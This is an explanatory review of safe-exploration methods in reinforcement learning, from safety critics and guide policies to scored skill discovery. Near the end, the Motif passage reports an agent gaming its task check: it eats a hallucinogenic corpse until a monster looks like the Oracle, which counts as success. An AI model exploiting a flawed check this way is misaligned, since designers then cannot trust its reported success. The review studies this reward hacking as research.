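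Imitation takes time, so SaGui also lets the guide choose some of the actions during training. Yang and colleagues tried two ways of sharing control. With *linear decay*, the guide chooses almost all the actions at first, and its share falls to zero. With the *control switch*, the student begins every episode, and the guide takes over after the first cost and stays in control until the episode ends. The student learns from both policies' actions. Extreme importance weights can destabilise this kind of learning, so SaGui keeps the weights between 0.1 and 2.

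The experiments used three robot tasks in the Safety Gym simulator. Each unsafe interaction costs 1, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps.

| Environment | Robot | Obstacles | New positions each episode | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Point | 1 hazard | None | 5 |
| Semi-dynamic | Car | 4 hazards, 4 vases | Goal | 8 |
| Dynamic | Point | 8 hazards, 1 vase | Goal and obstacles | 25 |

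Yang and colleagues compared SaGui with five baselines. Four came from training SAC-Lagrangian and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) both from scratch and after the pre-training described earlier. CPO makes only small changes to the policy to try to keep it within the limit. The fifth, EGPO, used an expert that already knew the target task and took over when the student acted unsafely.

On average over ten runs, only EGPO and SaGui with the control switch stayed within the cost limit throughout training. SAC-Lagrangian and CPO exceeded it early on when they learned from scratch, and in the dynamic environment they never became safe. Linear decay also exceeded the limit in the semi-dynamic and dynamic environments. EGPO's expert gave it high returns from the beginning, but SaGui with the control switch soon reached similar returns without an expert. When the learned policies acted alone,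 only SaGui's student was both safe and successful in all three environments.

Both policies had to contribute experience. When only the student acted, it exceeded the limit early in training but eventually became safe. When only the guide acted, costs stayed low, but the student never learned a good, safe policy for the task.

These are averages, so single episodes could still have exceeded the limit. An earlier version of the work, *Training and Transferring Safe Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022), says more cautiously that the method "almost completely prevents" violations. The guide also takes over only after a cost occurs. That is acceptable with a limit of 5 or 25 contacts, but too late if the first contact injures someone.

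*Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026) uses a similar handover for changing lanes. A teacher trained on one highway replaces the student's action when recent costs exceed the current threshold, which also mainly reduces repeated harm.

### Transferring an estimate of danger

A designer can also transfer knowledge of what is dangerous without transferring a whole way of behaving. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained a *safety critic*, which estimates the probability that an action will eventually lead to failure. It learns like an ordinary value function, with failures in place of rewards:

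Q_safe(s,a) = 1 if s is a failure, and otherwise γ_safe·E[Q_safe(s',a')]

SQRL removes every action whose estimated chance of failure exceeds a chosen limit and rescales the remaining probabilities. Suppose an exploration policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the critic estimates a 30% chance of failure for the first. If the limit is 10% and the other two are below it, the first action's probability becomes zero and the others rise to 0.67 and 0.33, so the second is still twice as likely as the third. In C-BET, this mask would be equivalent to setting the dangerous action's combined logit to minus infinity, so f_e would not have to learn by trial and error to outweigh f_i.

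The critic needs experience of failure, but if random actions follow a careful one, the careful action may also appear to lead to failure. SQRL therefore trains the critic on episodes in which the mask is already active. During pre-training it also favours actions just below the risk limit, because these give the clearest evidence of where the boundary lies.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested transfer in three simulated environments. In the first, an agent with unsteady movements had to reach a goal beyond two lava pits, and it fell into the lava about 1% of the time while learning. In the second, a four-legged robot learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second and then at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time, roughly a third as often as without the critic. In the third, a robot hand dropped a cube less often than with any other method, but an unconstrained agent was better at turning the cube.

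The safety guarantee behind SQRL assumes that the critic is accurate, pre-training has covered everything the agent will encounter, and a safe action always exists. It also assumes that any action that can lead directly to failure does so with a probability above the limit, so it does not cover the small, repeated risks that a curious agent may have good reason to accept. The experiments did not meet all these conditions, and the robots still fell.

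Discounting can also make the estimated risk too low. With a γ_safe of 0.9, a fall that is certain to happen 22 steps ahead gives an estimate of 0.9²² ≈ 0.098, which is under a 10% limit. The mask might then not block the agent until it is too late to turn back.

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) adds a recovery policy, which learns only to reduce risk and tries to bring the agent back to safety. The task policy, which learns only to earn reward, proposes an action. If the safety critic's risk estimate for that action is too high, the recovery policy acts instead.

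Before task training begins, the critic and the recovery policy learn from recorded violations. For navigation tasks, these recordings came from steering the agent towards the nearest obstacle. When a robot had to pick up a block without toppling others, the method worked well with just 1,000 recorded steps. Performance was much worse without this early training, but only somewhat worse if the critic and recovery policy stopped learning once task training began.

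When the recovery policy intervenes, the task policy learns as if its own proposed action had led to the result. In effect, the recovery policy becomes part of the environment, like the fixed robot controller in residual policy learning. Without this relabelling, the task policy could keep proposing dangerous actions and not learn that they have no effect, and in tests it rarely succeeded.

Thananjeyan and colleagues measured the ratio of successes to violations, after adding 1 to each count. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in six simulated environments, and about three times as high on a physical surgical robot, with three runs per method. The ratio alone does not show how much harm occurred, since 19 successes without a violation and 1,999 successes with 99 violations both give a ratio of 20. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when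 violations occurred, so the critic had detected the risk but the recovery policy could not prevent the violation. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the system could instead call a human supervisor when the critic detects a risk.

### Starting from a policy known to be safe

The agent also does not need to learn from failures if it starts with a policy known to be safe. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) studies an agent that explores without any reward and must later plan for whatever reward it is given. Like ActSafe, the paper's method, SWEET, needs an initial safe policy, here a baseline whose expected cost is below the limit by a known margin.

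SWEET begins with the baseline and builds a model of the environment. For every other policy, it adds an upper bound on the model's error to the estimated cost. It uses a policy only if this total is no more than the cost limit minus an allowance for random actions. With a limit of 0.10 and an allowance of 0.02, the total can be at most 0.08, so a policy with an estimated cost of 0.04 and an error bound of 0.06 is excluded. When more data reduces the error bound to 0.03, the policy becomes available. Among the available policies, SWEET chooses the one with the largest error bound because trying it can provide the most new information about the environment.

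With high probability, every policy that SWEET uses has an expected cost within the limit. Huang, Yang and Liang prove that SWEET needs as many episodes as the best methods without a safety constraint, up to constant factors, in environments with a finite number of states and in some larger ones with a simple underlying structure.

Mixing policies helps explain this result. Suppose the baseline has an expected cost of 0.02, a riskier policy has an expected cost of 0.50, and the limit is 0.10. An agent that follows the riskier policy in one episode out of six has an expected cost of exactly 0.10. It may need about six times as many episodes to learn what it would by always following the riskier policy, but six is a constant factor. "Zero violation" may also mean little for a single episode, since one in six here has an expected cost five times the limit.

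Li and colleagues extend such guarantees to agents with several objectives. Their agent explores before it is told how much each objective matters, and can then plan for any preferences without exploring further. The part of the error due to exploration shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of episodes, so halving it takes four times as many episodes. If the agent knows a safe policy but not its cost, it can estimate the cost cautiously and still avoid violations. If it knows neither, the total violation isn't zero, but it stays below a constant however long training continues.

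*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses a cautious policy, obtained from a simulator or earlier data, as a fallback. Its method, SOOPER, predicts the episode's total cost if the agent takes its next action and then follows the fallback policy. Suppose the limit is 10, the cost so far is 4, and there is no discounting. If the predicted remaining cost is 3, the agent may take the action. If it is 7, the total would reach 11, so the fallback takes over. Unlike SaGui's control switch, this rule can intervene before any harm occurs.

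SOOPER trains the agent partly inside a learned model of the environment. A simulated episode ends when the fallback policy would take over, and the agent then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the fallback would get. The agent therefore learns to look for safe behaviour that gets more reward than the fallback.

SOOPER satisfied the safety constraint throughout training in five simulated tasks where the fallback had learned under different physical conditions. It also controlled a real race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, the car eventually earned about twice as much reward as the fallback and satisfied the constraint throughout. The formal guarantee depends on assumptions about how smoothly the environment behaves and on the fallback being safe.

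### Safety limits on a walking robot

*From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues, 2025) applies a cost constraint to open-ended learning on a real four-legged robot. Its method, URSA, learns many ways of walking, with a reward for moving forward steadily. The designers specify which states are safe, essentially those in which the robot is upright. A cost critic predicts the discounted sum of future costs for each gait, and the robot is trained to keep this sum at or below zero.

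URSA uses two Lagrange multipliers, one for safety and one for following the chosen gait. Neural networks set both according to the robot's state and gait, so the robot can act cautiously in one posture and explore freely in another. As the safety multiplier approaches its maximum of 1, the reward and the chosen gait lose their influence on the update. URSA also adds only safe states to its collection of gaits. If safe states have negative costs, however, they can offset the cost of a fall, so a total cost of zero does not guarantee that the robot never fell.

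After five hours of data collection on the robot, the researchers simulated damage by disabling joints or whole legs. URSA did better than all the baselines in three of five damage scenarios in two runs on the real robot, and in five of nine in simulation. The main results measure the variety of gaits, the returns after damage and the accuracy of speed control, but not how often the robot fell. They therefore show that useful exploration is possible under a safety constraint, but not how much harm the constraint prevented. A person also had to return the robot to its training area whenever it left.

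### Where the protection comes from

SaGui, SQRL and Recovery RL all need either a setting where failures do no harm or recordings of earlier failures. A simulator can provide such a setting for a robot that falls over, but it may represent injuries or rare accidents poorly. An exploration policy that tends to enter hazardous states could be useful in a harmless setting, because it would collect many examples of failure. Quessy, Richardson and East (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision*, used unsupervised exploration to produce both failures and successful attempts for later safe learning. They found it easy to generate a lot of data but hard to balance variety with quality.

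SWEET and SOOPER need a safe policy instead. Li and colleagues suggest a cautious rule-based controller for a self-driving car. But someone has to show that the controller is safe in the new environment, and its safety record may come from conditions that no longer apply.

These methods also depend on new hazards resembling earlier ones. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that SaGui's source environment may provide no useful safety information if the costs or the situations the agent meets change. SQRL coped with a change in foot friction, but the failure it had to avoid was still a fall. A critic that has learned about lava could give an exposed electric cable a low risk estimate. Srinivasan and colleagues leave such unfamiliar inputs to future work.

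SOOPER deals with this partly by adding its model's uncertainty to the predicted cost. It also adds that uncertainty to the reward, which encourages the agent to explore where the model is uncertain. The agent can investigate unfamiliar situations as long as the predicted cost, including the added uncertainty, stays within its budget. This works only if the model's uncertainty is high in unfamiliar situations.

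Finally, someone has to specify what counts as unsafe. SQRL needs only a label for failure, such as a dropped cube, which is easier to provide than a complete list of forbidden actions. URSA relies on safe states defined by hand, and Grillotti and colleagues leave it to future work to learn these boundaries from data. If the constraints don't cover broken vases, a guide can satisfy all of them and still break vases. Human feedback could supply part of the missing information by changing what the exploration policy learns to seek.

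### What caution costs

A safety constraint can delay the first reward or make it impossible to find. In the example with three actions, suppose the first action is harmless and is the only way to the goal, but the critic wrongly classifies it as harmful. The mask then reduces the chance of success from 0.7 to zero. Because the agent never tries the action, it gets no direct evidence that the critic is wrong. A misleading f_i would still leave the action some probability, so the agent could eventually try it and learn from the result.

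Such mistakes add up over a long task. If only one route completes the task and the critic has an independent 5% chance of wrongly blocking each action on it, a five-step task is impossible 23% of the time and a twenty-step task 64% of the time. More training does not help as long as the mask stays the same.

Even an accurate critic can make the agent slower. In SQRL's lava environment, the agent took a long route around the pits under a 5% risk limit and the short route between them under a 20% limit. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how harmful a fall would be.

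Exploring safely before looking for reward can also waste time. Wendl and colleagues criticise methods that first try to enlarge the set of known safe policies without considering the task, because these methods have to train an extra policy to do this and the agent may perform arbitrarily badly at the task in the meantime. SOOPER combines the task reward and the exploration bonus from the start, which it can do only when the task reward is available.

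Quessy and colleagues observed extreme caution in simulated navigation. Their agents used demonstrations to estimate which states were safe and updated this estimate during training. With too few demonstrations, an agent often failed to reach the goal, and each failure made its estimated safe region smaller. After 50 updates, one agent predicted that every move would be unsafe and stayed where it started.

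Their remedy, *optimistic forgetting*, deletes the most recent episodes from the training data when returns are too low. In the simplest task, this reduced the number of demonstrations needed from 125 to 25. In a harder one, the agent reached the goal with 125 demonstrations, but without forgetting it had failed regardless of the number. However, forgetting could delete evidence of a real hazard, and it works only if some of the original demonstrations reach the goal, so it does not help an agent that still has to discover where the reward is.

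## Changing what the exploration policy finds interesting

Most of the remedies so far leave the exploration policy as it is. A designer could instead change the pre-training reward so that the policy never learns to seek out broken vases or toggle doors pointlessly, and therefore doesn't bring these behaviors into a new environment.

The simplest change is to multiply the intrinsic reward by a score w that is high for desirable states and low for undesirable ones. With C-BET's reward for rare changes, w would have to be very low. In the earlier example, breaking a fourth vase earned ten times as much as opening a door for the fortieth time, so w must be below 0.1 for the breakage to earn less. If the score works, breakages also stay rare, which raises their bonus. The first breakage after a count reset earns 0.5w, so w must be below 0.025 for it to earn less than the 0.0125 for the fortieth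 door opening. Only a score of zero removes the incentive completely, and it still doesn't penalize breaking the vase.

Researchers have tested such scores mainly in *unsupervised skill discovery*, where an agent learns many distinct behaviours, called skills, without a task reward. One network represents them all as π(a|s,z), where the vector z selects the skill. A controller can later solve a task by choosing among the frozen skills.

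### Rolling, flipping and trespassing

METRA, on which most of the methods below build, learns a function φ that turns each state into a vector. Its reward is

r = (φ(s') − φ(s))·z

METRA keeps φ from changing by more than 1 in a single step. If z is (1, 0), a step that changes φ by (0.6, 0.8) earns a reward of 0.6, and a step that changes it by (−1, 0) earns −1. Each skill therefore learns to travel as far as it can in the direction of its z, and together the skills spread over the reachable states.

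This reward doesn't depend on how the agent travels or what it passes through. *Do's and Don'ts* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) lists tripping, rolling and entering pitfalls among the results of skill discovery. In its experiments with METRA, a simulated four-legged robot learned mainly to roll. *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (Yang, Moerland and colleagues, 2025) found that METRA's skills made a simulated two-legged robot called Cheetah flip over in more than 70% of episodes. On a real robot, such behavior could cause damage, so Grillotti and colleagues added a cost constraint to skill discovery. The methods below change the reward instead.

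### Videos of good and bad behaviour

DoDont, the method that Kim and colleagues propose, learns its score from videos. A network p̂ receives two successive frames and estimates the probability that they come from a video of desirable behaviour. It trains as an ordinary classifier, with a label of 1 for pairs from "do" videos and 0 for pairs from "don't" videos, and then stays frozen. The reward becomes

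r = p̂(s,s') × (φ(s') − φ(s))·z

The main experiments on movement used eight videos, four of each kind, although the abstract gives the total as fewer than eight. When the "do" videos showed running and the "don't" videos showed random movement, the four-legged robot learned to run upright in all directions, including ones not shown in the videos. One video of each kind was enough for it to learn to run.

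The bad examples mattered too. In one variant, Kim and colleagues raised every score below 0.5 to 0.5, so that undesirable behaviour kept at least half its reward. The robot then took much longer to learn to run.

One test of hazards treated the left side of an environment as dangerous and the right side as safe. *Safe state coverage* added 1 for each safe place the agent visited and subtracted 1 for each dangerous one. METRA explored both sides, while DoDont largely kept to the right. A handwritten score of 1 on the right and 0 on the left did even better, so DoDont's videos offer no advantage when the designer can state the rule exactly. The videos were more useful for preventing flips. A handwritten reward that favored running and penalized flipping failed with Cheetah because running sometimes triggered the penalty.

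Multiplying the discovery reward by the score also worked better than adding the score to it. Suppose that visiting a new place in the hazardous area has a discovery reward of 1 and a score of 0, while standing still in the safe area has a discovery reward of 0 and a score of 1. Adding the score with a weight of 0.5 gives a total reward of 1 for visiting the hazardous place and 0.5 for standing still. With a weight of 2, standing still earns 2, so the agent has less reason to explore. Multiplication gives both a reward of 0, so the agent earns a reward only for visiting new places in the safe area.

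But multiplying by the score may create a loophole. Without the score, METRA's rewards add up to (φ(s_T) − φ(s_0))·z over an episode of T steps, so an agent that returns to its starting point earns nothing. With the score, an agent could go forward through a safe area, return through a hazardous one where the score is zero, and keep the reward for the outward trip. It would earn more on an open plain by continuing forward, but in a walled room it might have a reason to cross the hazard repeatedly.

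Making even a few videos also took a lot of training. For the movement tasks, Kim and colleagues made the "do" videos by training expert agents on the true task reward for more than two million steps. A designer who could do that for every task would have less need for an exploration policy. Kim and colleagues suggest that ordinary or computer-generated videos might eventually replace these recordings.

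### Preferences between trajectories

Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, ask a person to compare the agent's behaviour while it is learning. This lets the person react to a danger that nobody foresaw, though only after the agent has found it. Their method, HaSD, adds a preference reward r_H to a skill-discovery reward r_D:

r = κ·r_H + r_D

The weight κ sets how much the preferences matter. The person sees two short stretches of behaviour and chooses the better one. The model adds up r_H over each stretch and uses the softmax function to turn the two sums into the probability that each stretch is chosen. Training adjusts r_H until these probabilities fit the recorded choices.

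At first κ is zero, because an agent that can barely move produces no behavior the person can usefully compare. The agent therefore explores without guidance, and any harm it does during this period has to be accepted as part of learning.

In one experiment, the agent learned skills in a round room with four hazardous areas. The underlying skill-discovery method, LSD, works like METRA but measures distance between states directly. A controller then learned to reach random goals by choosing a frozen skill at every step. The controller received a reward only at the goal and had no information about the hazards. The experiment also included SMERL, which first learns to satisfy the preferences and then varies its behaviour.

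| Skills from | Goals reached | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| LSD, no preferences | 99.5% | 12.0 |
| HaSD | 98.5% | 6.7 |
| SMERL, learned preferences | 68.9% | 3.9 |
| SMERL, true preference reward | 75.6% | 9.5 |

HaSD nearly halved the cost and reached almost as many goals. The LSD result shows how much harm an agent did when it reused frozen behaviour, learned without any cost signal, in a task with hazards. This is close to a measurement missing from the C-BET experiments. But Hussonnois and colleagues did not train a controller without skills, so there is no baseline for the harm from ordinary learning.

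Preferences can also direct exploration away from useless novelty. In another room, the simulated annotator preferred behaviour that pushed a box far from its starting point. With all five robots tested, HaSD's skills moved the box over more of the room than LSD's did.

Most of these preferences came from a formula rather than a person, usually with no limit on the number of comparisons. With only 40 comparisons in the round room, HaSD satisfied the preferences about as well as LSD, which used no comparisons. The authors also made 1,400 comparisons themselves in about an hour and used them to train a preference model. The resulting skills were similar in quality to those learned from the formula's preferences, though less consistent.

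### Descriptions in words

FoG, the method in *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*, replaces the human judge with a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data. FoG multiplies METRA's reward by a score f(s'), which is 1 for a desirable state and usually 0 for an undesirable one.

When the agent receives numerical observations, ChatGPT or Claude writes the scoring function. For Cheetah, this function checks whether the body has tilted by more than 90 degrees. When the agent sees images, CLIP, a model that matches images with text, compares each image with two descriptions, such as "The simulated two-leg robot flips over" and "The simulated two-leg robot stands normally". The score is 1 if the desirable description fits better.

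In the image version of Cheetah, FoG explored about as widely as METRA and flipped far less often. DoDont flipped in more than 35% of episodes because its classifier relied on the colour of the floor instead of the robot's posture. The original DoDont experiments on posture avoided this problem because the videos showed a plain floor and the agent learned from numerical observations.

FoG relied on floor colour to mark hazardous areas. Yang and colleagues described the two sides of Cheetah's environment as "Yellow-Orange" and "Green-Blue" because nothing else in the images indicated direction. This worked in an environment where colour indicated location. Elsewhere, a policy with the same colour preference would avoid harmless floors and enter dangerous areas that had the preferred colour.

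They also tested how accurate the score has to be by reversing it at random. The robot flipped more often as the error rate rose, but the number of places it visited hardly changed. Even when half the scores were reversed, which makes the score useless, coverage fell only from 29 to 26.7. A designer who checks only how widely the agent explores could therefore miss a score that has stopped working.

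### A few dozen labels

Luan, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *COLLIE*, avoid training a separate scoring model. A labeller marks short stretches of behaviour as bad (0), neutral (1) or good (2). For any state, COLLIE measures the distance in φ to the nearest example of each kind, d₀, d₁ and d₂, and computes

w(s) = Σ_k k·exp(−d_k) / Σ_j exp(−d_j)

If the distances to the nearest bad, neutral and good examples are 0.5, 2 and 3, w is about 0.3. If the bad and good distances are swapped, w is about 1.7. The method then multiplies METRA's reward by w. Because φ reflects how many steps separate two states, an upright robot and a fallen one can be far apart in φ even if they are in the same place.

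The score depends only on the differences between the distances. A state at distances 12, 10 and 12 gets the same score of 1 as one at distances 3, 1 and 3, even though the first is much further from anything the labeller has seen. COLLIE therefore has no built-in way to avoid unfamiliar hazards. It partly compensates by requesting labels for behaviour unlike any already labelled.

For most tasks, the main experiments used 40 stretches of 20 states each, labelled by a fixed rule. Luan and colleagues compared COLLIE with METRA, with a version of DoDont that trains on experience collected during learning, and with a handwritten score. The table gives the percentage of visited places that were safe, averaged over five runs.

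| Robot and rule | METRA | DoDont, online version | COLLIE | Handwritten score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, stay in the northern quarter | 20.4 | 93.4 | 96.9 | 92.6 |
| Ant, stay inside a circle | 23.9 | 36.7 | 80.9 | 94.3 |
| Ant, avoid four holes | 74.7 | 83.2 | 90.6 | 98.9 |
| Humanoid, avoid four holes | 82.3 | 84.2 | 90.5 | 91.2 |

On the circle task, real labellers gave almost the same safe coverage as the rule, 361 compared with 362. But an accurate score doesn't always keep exploration safe. In a Safety Gym room with scattered hazards, only 37% of the places visited were safe even with the handwritten score, compared with 28% for METRA.

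Each place also counts only once in these percentages, however long the agent stays there. On the circle task, Luan and colleagues ran randomly chosen skills without further training, with a penalty of 20 for every step outside the circle. COLLIE's skills averaged a return of −913, which implies dozens of steps outside per episode. An older method whose skills hardly left the starting point averaged 210.

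COLLIE also introduces its score gradually, over about the first fifth of training, because sudden changes disrupt learning. Like HaSD, it begins with unguided exploration, so it needs a setting where early mistakes do no harm. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) likewise uses human input during discovery instead of building in the designer's knowledge beforehand.

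### When two sensible rewards combine badly

A score can make the exploration policy behave well on its own, but the policy is only useful once the agent has a task. In one case reported in *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023), an apparently sensible exploration reward led to strange behaviour when combined with a task reward.

Motif's agent plays NetHack, which often describes events in short messages such as "The door opens." The language model Llama 2 compared the messages in 500,000 pairs of observations and chose the one in each pair that suggested better play. A reward model learned to predict these choices, in much the same way as HaSD's r_H. Motif sets the reward for the lower-scoring half of messages to zero and divides each remaining reward by the cube of the number of times its message has appeared in the episode. Opening a second door therefore earns an eighth as much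 as opening the first.

The division was essential. The language model sensibly favoured picking up weapons and armour, but the agent had no actions for using them. Without the division, the agent got stuck trying to use them.

An agent trained with Motif's reward alone killed more monsters, gained more experience, lived longer and even scored higher than an agent trained on the game's score. The score also includes points for killing the player's pet. Agents trained on the score killed it 99.4% of the time, compared with 33.4% for Motif's agents, though the latter figure varied widely between runs. The reward model rated messages about kicking the pet among the lowest, but the cut-off at zero meant that they carried no penalty.

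Klissarov and colleagues then added Motif's reward to the reward for a very hard task, in which the goal is to find a character called the Oracle more than five levels down in the dungeon. The agent trained on both rewards succeeded in about 30% of episodes, whereas no earlier method had made meaningful progress without human demonstrations. However, the agent almost never left the first level.

The agent had learned to survive for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mould, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. It killed the mould and ate the corpse, which made other monsters appear to it as random characters from the game. It then approached a monster without attacking it, though it risked being attacked. If the agent survived and the hallucination lasted long enough, the monster eventually looked like the Oracle. The environment then marked the task complete, because it checked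 only whether a nearby character appeared to be the Oracle.

Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", meaning that combining two rewards produces misaligned behaviour even though each leads to acceptable behaviour alone. An agent trained only on the Oracle reward did not discover the trick. With Motif's reward, the agent learned to fight and survive, which made the trick possible, and the task reward then made it worthwhile. With the weights in the experiment, finding the Oracle was worth as much as 5,000 messages with an intrinsic reward of 1.

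The task reward was flawed, so this is also a case of reward hacking. Motif led the agent to the reward in a way nobody intended, rather than away from it. A better exploration policy can make a flaw in the task reward easier to find, even if the policy does not itself favor harmful behavior.

The result would have been hard to predict by inspecting either reward. When Klissarov and colleagues reworded the instructions to the language model without changing their meaning much, the combined agent learned to go down the dungeon to look for the real Oracle. The same rewording made no significant difference on the ordinary score task. The researchers also closed the loophole by counting success only when the agent was not hallucinating. The agent still solved the task, but less often.

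Motif's agent learned from both rewards together, but C-BET's frozen logits could have a similar effect because they also influence which rewards the agent finds. A designer would therefore have to test the exploration policy on the task as well as in pre-training.

### What a narrower interest leaves out

Every score narrows what the agent practises, and a later task may need behaviour that the score excludes. A robot that has learned to avoid the southern half of a building will be slow to find a reward there. With C-BET's rule, f_e could eventually overcome this avoidance, but a controller that can only choose among frozen skills cannot overcome it if none of those skills goes south.

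In HaSD, a larger κ produced skills that avoided the hazards more reliably but covered less of the room. The trade-off was also clear in the SMERL agent with learned preferences, which had the lowest average cost but missed nearly a third of the goals. Hussonnois and colleagues also trained a single policy that receives κ as an input, so a user can choose the balance after training without giving more feedback.

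A stricter score doesn't always make an agent safer. When FoG gave flipped states a score of 0, the four-legged robot stayed near its starting point and still flipped in a little under 20% of episodes. With a score of 0.1, it explored much more widely and stopped flipping. Yang and colleagues suggest that a score of 0 can restrict exploration too much.

Results were worse with several requirements at once. When Cheetah had to both stay upright and avoid one side, a state scored 1 only if it met both conditions. The robot learned not to flip but did not learn to avoid the forbidden side. In other cases it met neither requirement or did not move at all.

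In the task with four holes, COLLIE's skills went around each hole but not into the area directly behind it, even though the score allowed it. The same happened with the handwritten score. Luan and colleagues trace this to METRA, which rewards each skill for distance in a fixed direction. After passing a hole, the agent earns the most reward by continuing straight ahead, so it has no reason to turn back. A reward hidden behind a hole would be hard to find with these skills, even though reaching it need not be dangerous.

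The designer's instructions can also encourage harm that they do not mention. When Klissarov and colleagues told the language model to prefer combat, one of the messages that rose most in its ranking was a prompt for the player to confirm an attack on the pet dog.

### New tasks in familiar places

DoDont, HaSD, FoG and COLLIE all include tests in which a controller reuses frozen skills for a new task. These tests change the goals but keep the environments in which the agents learned the skills, including any hazards. In a simulated kitchen, Yang and colleagues could steer a robot arm's skills towards different areas but found no way to use those skills to solve tasks better. NetHack generates a new dungeon for every game, but Motif's agent kept receiving its intrinsic reward in those dungeons, so it did not depend on a frozen policy.

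These studies show that a designer can change what an agent learns to seek, and that the change can persist when the task changes. They do not show whether an agent that has learned to avoid the hazards in one room will avoid different hazards in another building.

*SLAC* (2025) is designed for a larger change of setting, from a simulator to a real robot. During pre-training without a task, it adds a safety reward that penalises collisions, excessive force, large actions and abrupt changes in action. It uses the same safety reward for all of its real-robot environments and tasks. A penalty for collisions can apply in a building the robot has never seen, though a preference for floors of a certain colour probably cannot. The safety reward would still not stop a robot from gently opening a valve that should stay closed.
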